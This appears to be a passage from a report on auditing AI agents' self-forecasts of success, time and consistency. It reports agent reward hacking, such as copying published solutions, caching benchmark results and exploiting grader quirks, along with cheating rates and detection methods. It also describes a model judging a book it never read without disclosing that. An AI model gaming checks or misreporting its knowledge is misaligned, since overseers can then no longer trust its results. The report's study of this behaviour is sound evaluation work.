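| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Qwen 3 Coder never asked a clarifying question. With strong encouragement, Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly every report, including 93% of the full ones. The same encouragement helped Claude Sonnet 4 but hurt DeepSeek-V2, so an auditor can't assume that "ask if anything is unclear" has the same effect on every agent.

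A model that doesn't ask questions may still have noticed that something is missing. Training on bug-repair tasks that allow no questions could teach it to continue anyway, and sometimes that works. Qwen 3 Coder repaired one date-handling bug by relying on what it remembered of internet standards, although the summary didn't state the correct behavior. Forecasts could help show whether a model noticed the gap, but Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't collect any. If a model forecast an 80% chance of success from the full report and 40% from the summary, it would have noticed the loss of information even if it never asked a question. If it forecast 80% both times, it would have missed the loss or wrongly believed it could make up for it.

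Later work has refined the experiments on missing information. *LHAW* (2026) removes chosen pieces of information from long tasks and flags "false confidence" when an agent acts on an assumption without checking it. The flag describes the agent's behavior during the attempt, not a probability it stated. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of missing information affect success on software tasks, in order to train models to ask more useful questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tests four leading models on 84 incomplete tasks and supplies the correct clarification at different set points in the work, whether or not the agent asks. This separates the value of the information from the agent's skill at noticing that it needs it. An auditor who allows questions should therefore record when each answer was given as well as its content.

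### A plea for humility

An informal test in 2026 suggests that telling a model to be careful is a poor substitute for listing what it can and can't read. A reader asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for its opinion of a passage about cricket in a 1977 biography of the English headmaster T. C. Fry. The publisher had printed only 2,000 copies, apparently nobody had digitized the book, and the model could not access the text. It nevertheless described the biographer's account as slightly too generous and attributed this to his admiration for Fry. The reader tried several reasoning settings, but the model's answers never disclosed that it hadn't seen the book.

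The reader then also asked the model to show epistemic humility and avoid unsubstantiated claims. At one setting, the model now disclosed that it had no access to the text. At the other settings, it gave much the same verdict as before but called it cautious or tentative.

This example is one question about one book, put to one model, and it isn't a forecast. The reader's wording also implied that the model could discuss the passage. But the example shows how a general instruction can change the tone of an answer without correcting the false assumption behind it. A specification would state the missing fact directly, for example "You do not have the text of this book and cannot look it up." The reader didn't try that, but an auditor could ask the same question with no warning, with the general plea and with the specific statement.

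### How long the work will take

A time limit is hard to state precisely. "Thirty minutes" may be a request that the agent can ignore or a cutoff that the harness enforces, and the agent may or may not have a clock. The amount of work an agent can do in that time also varies. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) points out that the same model generates text at different speeds on different hardware, and that some providers sell a faster mode of the same model. A limit on tokens or tool calls transfers better between providers, but a user with a deadline cares about minutes.

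The model also can't observe its own speed while it writes. Garikaparthi asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, then timed them. The tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o, while two small open models guessed too low, at 0.78 and 0.55 times. The large models' estimates rose somewhat with the actual durations, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.35, but the small models' estimates showed no clear relationship.

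Garikaparthi also asked models which of two tasks would take longer. GPT-5 chose correctly on only 2 of 11 pairs in which the task that looked harder was quicker, which suggests that it judged duration by apparent difficulty. Apparent difficulty is usually a good guide, and the models were nearly always right on randomly chosen pairs. The 11 pairs therefore understate how well the models rank ordinary tasks.

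By October 2026, stronger agents had become much better at judging time on longer jobs. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) collected 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to research projects. They asked each agent how many minutes it would need, then timed a separate run with no time limit. In another experiment, they told the agent to work for a set time, usually testing three lengths, each four times the previous one. Fable 5.1 ran in Anthropic's coding harness, Claude Code, and the two OpenAI models ran in OpenAI's equivalent, Codex.

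| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median time taken | 13 min | 6 min | 10 min |
| Typical error of forecast | 2.6 times | 3.8 times | 2.9 times |
| Typical error when told how long to work | 2.9 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| Runs within 5% of the time requested | 4% | 39% | 63% |

Most forecasts were too long, whereas people usually underestimate how long their own work will take. The forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the real durations, which means that much of Sol's error was a consistent overestimate by a factor of about three. An auditor could correct for this by dividing each forecast by that factor.

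An earlier trial by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko shows why this proportion matters. Two older agents had to rebuild software from scratch. Both forecast about an hour and a half for nearly every program, and neither could tell a long job from a short one. Claude Opus 4.8 still looked well calibrated, with a mean forecast of 99 minutes against an actual mean of 85, because its usual guess happened to match its pace. A model that always forecasts 70% on tasks with a 70% success rate would look well calibrated for the same reason. GPT-5.5 looked poorly calibrated, with a mean forecast of 72 minutes against an actual mean of 17.5.

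In another trial, the agents forecast how long they would take from the task's text alone, then with documentation, and then after trying things out with tools. The extra information didn't consistently reduce their errors, and Sol's forecasts, already too long, grew longer. Seeing the exact items had improved forecasts of accuracy on exam questions, but reading more about a program evidently doesn't help an agent predict its own speed.

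The trials also included a version of the generic-subject control. Fable 5 and Sol forecast that a skilled human would need three to four times as long as they would, but that "a frontier AI agent" would need only slightly longer. Their forecasts may rest mostly on general ideas about AI agents. But a frontier agent might really take about as long as they do, so this result doesn't prove that they lack self-knowledge.

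### What agents do with the time

Requesting a longer working time affected some agents far more than others. When the requested time grew 16-fold on the same task, Astra worked 12.1 times as long, Sol 5.0 times and Fable 1.9 times. Fable's working time depended mostly on its own estimate of what the task needed. The difference between agents persisted when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code, so it came mainly from the models.

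Fable gave the most accurate forecasts but was the worst at keeping to a requested time. Astra was the best at keeping time, despite its less accurate forecasts. An agent can follow a clock without knowing how much work a task involves. When asked how long a finished run had taken, Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07 if the transcript contained timestamps and other time cues, and by 5.38 without them. The specification should therefore include whether the agent can check the time.

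An agent can keep to the time allowed without making good use of it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 Astra runs that ended on time, excluding the exam questions. Only 11 runs had a result still changing, or a necessary job still running, near the end. In 24, the agent went back over earlier work, and in 14 it ran an explicit sleep command after it appeared to have finished.

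Asking agents to work longer seldom improved their results. From the shortest request to the longest, scores stayed the same on 62% to 64% of tasks, depending on the agent, and rose on only 23% to 25%. That leaves about 13% of tasks on which Astra's score fell, even though it worked about 12 times as long. Each agent made only one run at each length, so chance probably explains many of the falls and a similar number of the gains. The gains could be large, though. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked for 15 minutes of work and 100% when asked for an hour.

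These figures probably understate the effect of a real limit, because the requests for short times weren't enforced. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, Fable thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock. A harness that stopped it at 75 seconds would have recorded a failure to answer.

AgentTime compares forecasts of duration with actual durations, but it does not include agents' forecasts of their chance of success within the time allowed, which an audit needs. An auditor could ask an agent for its chance of success with a ten-minute limit and again with a sixty-minute limit, then enforce each limit in separate runs. An agent that forecasts 50% and 80% but succeeds 50% of the time under both limits has overestimated how much the extra fifty minutes would help.

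## Stating what counts as success and over how many attempts

Two people can disagree about whether an agent's finished work succeeded. In software, a change can pass automated tests of the program's behavior even though the project's maintainers would refuse to merge it into the official code. An agent's forecast of success therefore means little until the auditor has specified who or what judges the work.

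### One patch, two verdicts

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C++ project. The task was to write a function, LOG_WARNING, that puts "warning:" before a message and sends it to the error output, and to use it for every warning in the program. For long warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output.

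A user would see the same text either way, but the maintainer's criteria require the whole message to go through the function. If somebody later changed where LOG_WARNING sends its text, Opus's version would send the first line of each long warning to the new place and the rest to the old one. The patch succeeds if the program only has to print the right warnings, but not if the maintainer has to be willing to merge it. A 95% forecast of success would be about right under the first criterion and much too high under the second.

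Most coding benchmarks count a task as solved if the patch passes the tests. In Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, an agent resolves a task if the tests that failed on the old code now pass and the tests that passed before still do. Such tests can't detect clumsy structure or missing documentation. Lu and colleagues point out that the tests can also reject a correct solution because it words an error message differently.

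### What reviewers reject

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, compared tests with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. Its patches passed the developers' own tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes.

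That zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because 11 of the 15 patches had already failed the tests and only the other four could show a disagreement between the two criteria. Even if maintainers would accept half of all patches that pass the tests, they would accept none in a sample of four about 6% of the time.

One of those four patches had an error in its main function that the tests missed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each patch acceptable, about a third of the time the original tasks took. So a patch that fails the stricter criterion may still save a developer most of the work.

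METR (2026) later ran a larger comparison, in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of those.

METR used that 68% as the standard for human work and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a rate of 34% became 50%. The models' acceptance rate was about 35 percentage points below their pass rate on the tests before this adjustment and about 24 points below it afterward. Both rates are for the same patches, so the models' skill can't explain the difference.

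An auditor who asks an agent to forecast the maintainer's decision should compare the forecast with the unadjusted rate. If maintainers accept only 68% of good human patches, an agent that writes equally good ones should forecast about 68%, and a forecast of 95% would be overconfident. The adjusted rate is better for judging how close an agent's work comes to a person's. The 68% may be somewhat low for everyday review, since the maintainers were judging old problems without their usual automated checks.

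METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't write acceptable code, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR expects better prompting could fix many of the remaining faults.

### Grading what a maintainer would merge

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) grades whether a maintainer would merge an agent's change. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers build tasks from projects they maintain. Each developer spent over 40 hours per task, partly on writing down what would make them accept or reject a solution.

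The grading largely follows the first version of the benchmark, which Lu and colleagues describe. Some criteria are blocking, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets, including minor ones such as readability.

Several of the checks go beyond ordinary tests. One runs the agent's own new tests on the original, broken code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the bug. Another limits which files the agent may change and by how much. When valid solutions could use different function names, a language model adapts the reference tests to the agent's code. A language model also judges style against the maintainer's written instructions.

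At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. They had scored 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. Kimi K3 fell much further, from 44.2% to 17.7%. The stricter criteria can't fully explain these drops, because the tasks also grew. Version 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria per task, and its reference solutions change 67% more files.

These scores are not success rates, so an auditor can't compare them directly with forecasts. Opus could score 45.5% by meeting every blocking criterion on half the tasks and averaging 91% on those. The auditor should compare the forecasts with the share of solutions that meet all the blocking criteria. That share can't be lower than the score, since no solution earns more than full marks.

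FrontierCode also deliberately leaves some requirements unstated. A prompt may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a parallel part, and an agent that repairs only the described bug fails. Cognition argues that users want agents to infer such requirements from an informal request. That ability is reasonable to measure, but an agent forecasting its success on such a task also has to guess which requirements it will be graded on.

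### Showing the agent the criterion

Cognition contrasts its own prompts with one from Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the task is to make a faster version of a software library for analyzing networks. The prompt explains how the hidden grader works but doesn't include the networks used in the test. The new library has to give the same results as the original on several listed kinds of network, and it has to run one operation at least 5,000 times as fast on average.

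Stating a criterion like this could change the forecast, the success rate or both. Suppose an agent forecasts 90% for the LOG_WARNING task and the maintainer accepts 5% of its patches. The auditor then adds that every line of a warning must go through the new function. The agent still forecasts 90%, but the maintainer now accepts 85%. The forecast is now nearly accurate because the agent already had the skill and lacked only the requirement. With the speed target, the forecast might change more. An agent could reasonably be confident if asked for a "faster" library, but should be less confident if the request says "5,000 times".

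METR's comparisons can't show how large these effects are, because METR graded finished patches and didn't ask the models for forecasts. In the 2025 comparison, it also hid the tests from the agent. Two results described earlier provide some evidence. GPT-5's professional work improved when the prompt told it to check its formatting, and models forecast their exam results slightly more accurately when Blandfort and Pawar explained how the evaluation worked. But neither study measured both the forecast and the success rate with and without the criterion stated.

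Telling the agent the success criterion also changes which ability the audit measures. Once the instructions mention the rule about warnings, the agent can succeed without working out the project's conventions for itself. This may not matter to someone who will write careful instructions, but anyone planning to send one-line requests needs to know how often the agent succeeds when it isn't told the rule.

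### When the agent aims at the grade

The main objection to showing an agent the success criterion is that the agent may satisfy it without doing the work. Developers call this reward hacking, which Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, defines as exploiting weaknesses in an objective or evaluation to get a good result without completing the intended task. NIST notes that models may learn to do this during training, when developers reward them for passing automated checks, and warns evaluators to look for loopholes in their own tasks.

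In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "protocol validity" to mean that an agent can't earn the score without the ability the benchmark claims to measure. In one of their cases, the task was to search for the smallest sorting network for 16 inputs. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that sorts any input by swapping each compared pair of values if they are in the wrong order. The task's metadata mentioned a known optimum of 60 comparisons, and that network was already public. The agent wrote out the published network, with no sign of a search, and received full reward.

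The agent broke no rule, and anyone who just needed a good sorting network would be happy with the answer. The reward is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence that the agent can search for such a network.

The visible criterion may also have contributed little to the problem here, because an agent told only to use as few comparisons as possible could have recalled the same published network. Shao and colleagues would fix the task by choosing an instance with no public solution and removing the reference optimum from the metadata. Neither change requires hiding the criterion.

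Other cases depend more on how the grader works. One speed test ran the program on the same inputs in the warm-up and the timed phase. The agent's code saved its results during the warm-up and looked them up once timing began, so the test measured a lookup of about 0.009 milliseconds. In another test, the task was to work out which variables in a dataset cause which others, but the software that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. Code that assumed this order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. Shao and colleagues constructed both cases as probes, so the cases show what is possible but not how often it happens.

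On a database task, the expected answers were in a folder the agent could read, but it ignored them and wrote a real solution, so the loophole didn't lead to a false score. On a summarization task, an agent read a chapter, stopped, and submitted nothing, and the grader gave it full marks even though the agent had used no trick.

The audit's most worrying figures come from Frontier Science, a set of research questions. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 made 960 attempts and passed 494 times (51%). Shao and colleagues found that 331 of those passes (67%) relied on a shortcut, usually finding the source paper and copying its solution. Only 17% of all attempts passed without one. The models' unaided success rate could be higher, because they might have solved some of the copied questions themselves. In five of the audit's 16 groups of runs, Shao and colleagues found no misleading scores.

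How often an agent takes shortcuts varies greatly by model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives Gray Swan's results from December 2026 for 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

These rates also depend on the scenarios. In October, the Center for AI Safety published its own measure, CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11% for Opus 5.5 on it, compared with Gray Swan's 4.1%. An auditor can use such results to decide how suspicious to be of a model, but can't subtract either rate from the model's success rate on other tasks.

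An agent that forecasts honestly can look miscalibrated if some tasks can be passed through shortcuts. Suppose an agent can properly complete 50 of 100 tasks and gets credit for another 20 through shortcuts, so its measured success rate is 70%. If it forecasts 50% because it counts only real solutions, the audit will record it as underconfident by 20 points. If it forecasts 70%, it will look perfectly calibrated to an auditor who doesn't know about the shortcuts. The specification should therefore state whether a result obtained by looking up the answer or exploiting the grader counts as a success.

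### Hidden checks and the record of the run

An auditor can tell the agent the rule while hiding the tests that apply it, as the Terminal-Bench prompt does. A program that only prints the expected answers for the visible examples will fail the hidden tests. SpecBench, a benchmark that Shao and colleagues cite, measures gaming as the gap between an agent's results on visible and hidden tests.

However, hidden tests don't catch copying, no matter how many there are, because a copied solution can be entirely correct. In METR's 2025 comparison, the agent sometimes found the human developer's finished patch on GitHub. METR discovered this by reading the records of the runs, and excluded the runs where it happened.

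The record of a run includes the agent's messages, its tool calls and the files it opened. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested ways of detecting gaming on programming problems where agents could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. A language model judge was very good at recognizing the clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only a little.

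Judges make more mistakes when the evidence is subtle. Shao and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 53 of the Frontier Science runs. It identified 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones. The code that assumed causes come before effects would be even harder to catch, because it looks like an ordinary modeling choice to anyone who doesn't know how the data was made.

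Human graders aren't a perfect standard either. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), two investment bankers separately judged agents' financial work against 2,464 yes-or-no criteria and agreed on 92.1% of them. The median task had 104 criteria. Even a grader who judged each criterion correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 104 right on only 35% of such tasks. Requiring work to meet every criterion would then fail a lot of good work by mistake.

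The pass threshold can matter as much as the checks. In MirrorCode, agents rebuild whole programs and must reproduce the original's output on hidden tests. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56% of tasks solved, but models that fail a task typically still pass at least 90% of its tests. If passing 90% of the tests counted as success, most of those failures would become successes.

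Telling the agent not to cheat may also help. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes be effective. They are easy to include and tell the agent which kind of success it is forecasting. The auditor still has to check the record, since an agent may ignore the instructions.

### At least once or every time

Some users need an agent to succeed at least once in k attempts, which pass@k measures, and others need it to succeed every time, which pass^k measures. Pass^k comes from tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark by Yao and colleagues in which agents deal with simulated customers. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

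pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For a set of tasks, the auditor calculates each measure separately for each task and then averages the results. Putting the average success rate into the formulas instead can give the wrong result, because each measure depends on how success rates vary across the tasks. The three sets of tasks below all have an average success rate of 80%.

| Chance of success on a single attempt | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
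|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the rest | 80% | 99.5% | 54% |
| 100% on four-fifths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

An agent with an 80% success rate could succeed five times in a row on anywhere from 33% to 80% of tasks. An auditor who runs each task only once can't tell where in that range the agent falls.

Repeated runs have to be independent for the formulas to hold. If the agent keeps notes from one attempt to the next, or an earlier run leaves files behind, the later attempts are a different task. The auditor should restore the original conditions before each run.

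Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of a task, and we want to estimate the chance that five runs would all succeed. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33%, but this method tends to give too high an answer, because an overestimate of the success rate raises the fifth power more than an equal underestimate lowers it. A better method is to look at every possible group of five runs from the ten. Of the 252 groups, 56 contain only successes, so the estimate is 22%.

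A manager can use the single-attempt rate to estimate what share of jobs an agent will complete if it tries each once. For an agent that issues refunds all day, pass^k is more useful, because one wrong payment in five may be too many. Pass@k suits an engineer who can run an agent several times, recognize a good result and keep the best one.

That last condition connects the number of attempts to the choice of criterion. Suppose 40% of an agent's patches pass the tests, but a maintainer would merge only half of those, roughly the proportion METR found. The engineer runs the agent up to ten times and takes the first patch that passes. She gets one 99.4% of the time, which is an excellent pass@10 score, but the maintainer would still merge only half of the patches she takes. More attempts can't make up for a lenient test, because they produce as many bad patches that pass as good ones.

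### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Even the best models are less consistent than their scores on a single try suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. All five scored 100% on the matching measure of whether a model can succeed at least once, so they had the ability to answer. The least consistent model had a much larger gap, scoring about 99% on the at-least-once measure and 19% on the consistency measure.

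Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, so it concentrates on known weak spots and the 86% doesn't apply to easy questions in general. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Each question needs only one reply and no tools, whereas an agent on a long job has many more chances to make a mistake. Google, which published the exam, says that leading models improved on it significantly in the previous six months.

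### Forecasting a run of successes

None of the main forecasting studies on programming tasks, by Barkan, Kaddour, Suvarna and their colleagues, asked models to estimate the chance that several attempts would all succeed.

Small errors in a single-attempt forecast can become large ones over several attempts. On the MLflow task described earlier, GLM-5.2 forecast a 96% chance of success and succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts, so it was overconfident by 5 points. If the forecast is treated as an independent 96% chance on each attempt, it implies an 82% chance of five successes in a row. Counted as in the example above, 59% of the possible groups of five among its 32 attempts contain only successes, so its forecast for five attempts would be overconfident by 23 points.

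But GLM-5.2's forecast may not have meant that. A 70% forecast can mean that each attempt has an independent 70% chance of success, or that there is a 70% chance the model can do the task every time and a 30% chance it can't do it at all. The chance of five successes in a row is 17% in the first case and 70% in the second. Because the single-attempt forecast doesn't distinguish these cases, an auditor who wants to know about consistency has to ask for pass^k separately.

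## Whether attempting the task corrects the claim

Before starting work, a model can base its forecast only on the task description and whatever files it may read. After ten minutes of work, it has also seen how the code is organized and which commands fail, and at the end it has a finished patch to inspect. If it uses this evidence well, an auditor should get a more accurate forecast by asking later.

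Kaddour and colleagues write a forecast as the probability of success given I, the information the model has when it is asked. Before the work, that information consists of the task and the repository. During the work it includes the record of the steps so far, and afterward it includes the finished patch. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* defines the forecast during the work in the same way, as the probability of eventual success given the history so far. The forecast doesn't cover whether the latest step was correct, because several different steps may be correct at any point in a long task.

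Useful evidence should spread a model's forecasts out. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks will succeed. A calibrated model that can't tell which ones will give every task 30%. Halfway through each attempt, it might give 60% to a third of the tasks and 15% to the rest, which still averages 30%. By the end, it should be near 100% or 0% on most of them. A model that starts out overconfident should also lower its average, but a lower average doesn't show that it has learned which tasks will fail, because it can lower its forecast for every task without learning that.

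### The same repairs, judged before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues had three models attempt 100 randomly chosen software repairs from SWE-bench Pro. A separate session of the same model made the forecasts. It could read files and search the code but not run anything, so it never saw test results. The study therefore measures what a model can tell by reading the work, and an agent that can run the project's tests might do better.

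The table gives the average forecast at each stage. The middle columns show forecasts from a model that had read the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the agent's steps.

| Model | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | After | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

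After attempting the task, GPT and Claude gave forecasts within three points of their earlier ones. Gemini's forecasts fell by 22 points but were still 55 points too high.

Reading the finished patch didn't visibly improve the models' ability to pick out the failures either. The AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude before the work, and 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 afterward. The earlier forecasts discriminated slightly better in all three cases, but the margins of error are much larger than the differences. GPT's earlier figure could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75. Three differences would all fall in the same direction one time in four by chance even if the comparisons were independent, and they aren't, because the models worked on the same tasks.

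A patch can mislead a model that reads it, as happened when an agent had to add a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the model gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, which was that the agent might not know the exact name the underlying software, Chromium, uses for the setting. After reading the patch, the model said the logic seemed sound and raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

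The forecasts in the middle columns fell for successful and failed repairs alike, and the averages for the two groups stayed within five points of each other, so the drop is weak evidence of learning. Claude's forecasts ended below its true success rate, but its confidence fell a little more on the repairs that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work, but with only 22 successes that could easily be chance.

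The wording of the questions also changed between stages. During the work, the model was prompted to consider whether the agent showed signs of confusion, while the standard prompt afterward was only to review the patch. Some of the fall, and some of the recovery at the end, may therefore be due to the change in wording rather than the evidence.

Favoritism toward the model's own work doesn't explain the high forecasts. In a smaller test (n = 25), GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91% compared with 72% for its own. GPT's patches succeeded more often on the full set of tasks, so both models' forecasts may have reflected a real difference in quality while overrating all the patches.

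### Asking the model to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a different prompt after the model had attempted the task. They told the model that its job was to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, and to report them before giving a probability. The average forecast fell to 61% for GPT, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

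In one case the bug-finding prompt clearly led to a better review. A patch for OpenLibrary, an online book catalog, was supposed to make a certain identifier appear in search results, but it failed. The patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the software fetches. The standard reviewer judged this consistent with the rest of the code and gave 85%. The reviewer with the bug-finding prompt followed the data further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the response, and gave 25%.

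Most of the average improvement could come from the prompt just making the model more pessimistic. When a model overrates nearly everything, any prompt that does this will improve its calibration, even if the model finds no bugs. To separate these effects, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the prompt lowered the forecasts for patches that worked and for patches that failed. If the prompt helps the model find real faults, it should lower the forecasts more for patches that failed.

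| Model | Fall on successful patches | Fall on failed patches | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

For GPT, the prompt lowered every estimate by about the same amount and added no information. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more on failed patches, which suggests that the prompt helped the models find faults. This evidence is not conclusive, because chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 18% and 9% of the time.

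Platt scaling, a simple statistical correction, improved GPT's calibration more than the prompt did. Kaddour and colleagues used it to fit a curve from past forecasts to past outcomes and adjust each forecast to match, which reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01. The method needs a set of known outcomes. It can make forecasts right on average, as a constant forecast of 70% can be, but it can't improve discrimination because it keeps the forecasts in the same order.

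Even with the bug-finding prompt, the models' forecasts were less accurate than predicting the model's true success rate for every task. That constant forecast would have had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The models' best scores were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. The prompt also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

Before attempting the tasks, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of them, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right. An engineer who asks three models for a prediction shouldn't treat their agreement as strong evidence that it is right.

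### Nine contracts in a row

A reviewer that reads one patch gets no feedback on its earlier forecasts. Barkan and colleagues gave models such feedback in their second experiment, which used the one-dollar contracts described earlier. Each model was offered nine contracts in sequence, each for one short Python problem, and could accept or decline each one. The earlier problems, decisions, submissions and results stayed in the model's context.

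Across all runs, half the contracts used problems that every model in the original group had solved, and half used problems that every one of them had failed. There are 512 possible sequences of nine contracts of these two kinds, and the experiment ran each sequence once. According to the model's instructions, accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence. When the model declined a contract, it was not told whether it would have succeeded.

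Every model was still overconfident at the ninth contract, but their decisions changed more than their forecasts did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its forecasts only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers, as a perfect forecaster would. Its profits rose even though its AUROC did not improve. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, with only slight gains in AUROC. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at nearly the same rate and roughly broke even. Greater capability didn't guarantee better results, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

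Barkan and colleagues conclude that profits rose mainly because some models declined more contracts, and not because they became better at telling good contracts from bad ones. Caution alone would not have been enough, though. The expected profit on each contract offered is

profit = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

A model that declines contracts at random lowers both shares equally and still earns nothing. To earn anything, it has to decline the right contracts, which requires some ability to tell them apart. A cautious model gains by using this ability, which it already had.

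Suppose a model considers 100 contracts, half of them solvable. It forecasts a 90% chance of success on 40 of the solvable ones and 20 of the unsolvable ones, and 80% on all the others. If it accepts every contract with a forecast above 50%, it accepts all 100 and makes no profit. If it raises its cutoff to 85%, it accepts 60 contracts, succeeds on 40, fails on 20 and earns $20. The forecasts are the same in both cases, with an AUROC of 0.70 and an average of 86%, which is 36 points too high. An auditor would think the model had become better at judging its own abilities if they looked only at profits, and that it had learned nothing if they looked only at forecasts.

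Barkan and colleagues interpret the high cutoffs as risk aversion. At its cutoff, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so the cutoff can be used to calculate how heavily it weighs losses against gains. A model with a cutoff of 80%, for example, acts as if losing a dollar were four times as bad as gaining a dollar is good. By this method, every model was averse to risk.

The same choices could also come from a model that has corrected its judgment but not its stated forecasts. After failing several times at tasks it gave an 80% chance, a model may treat its own "80%" as an even chance while still stating 80%. The experiment can't distinguish this from risk aversion, because the calculation assumes the model acts on the probabilities it states.

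The choice of problems probably made it easier for models to tell which ones they could solve than it would be in ordinary work. The experiment left out the 676 problems that some models solved and others failed, so a model needed only to recognize which problems are easy or hard for AI systems in general. The contracts therefore don't test whether experience teaches a model about its own strengths.

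### A forecast after every tool call

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten agents, five using OpenAI models and five using Claude models, try to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks. After every tool call, each agent estimated its own chance of succeeding within its 70-call limit, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its patch. The researchers told the agents that accurate estimates mattered more than success.

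All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the agents became familiar with the tasks. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Discrimination was significantly better after submission than after the first tool call in only four of the ten set-ups, all with OpenAI models. Models that could reason before answering did no better than the others.

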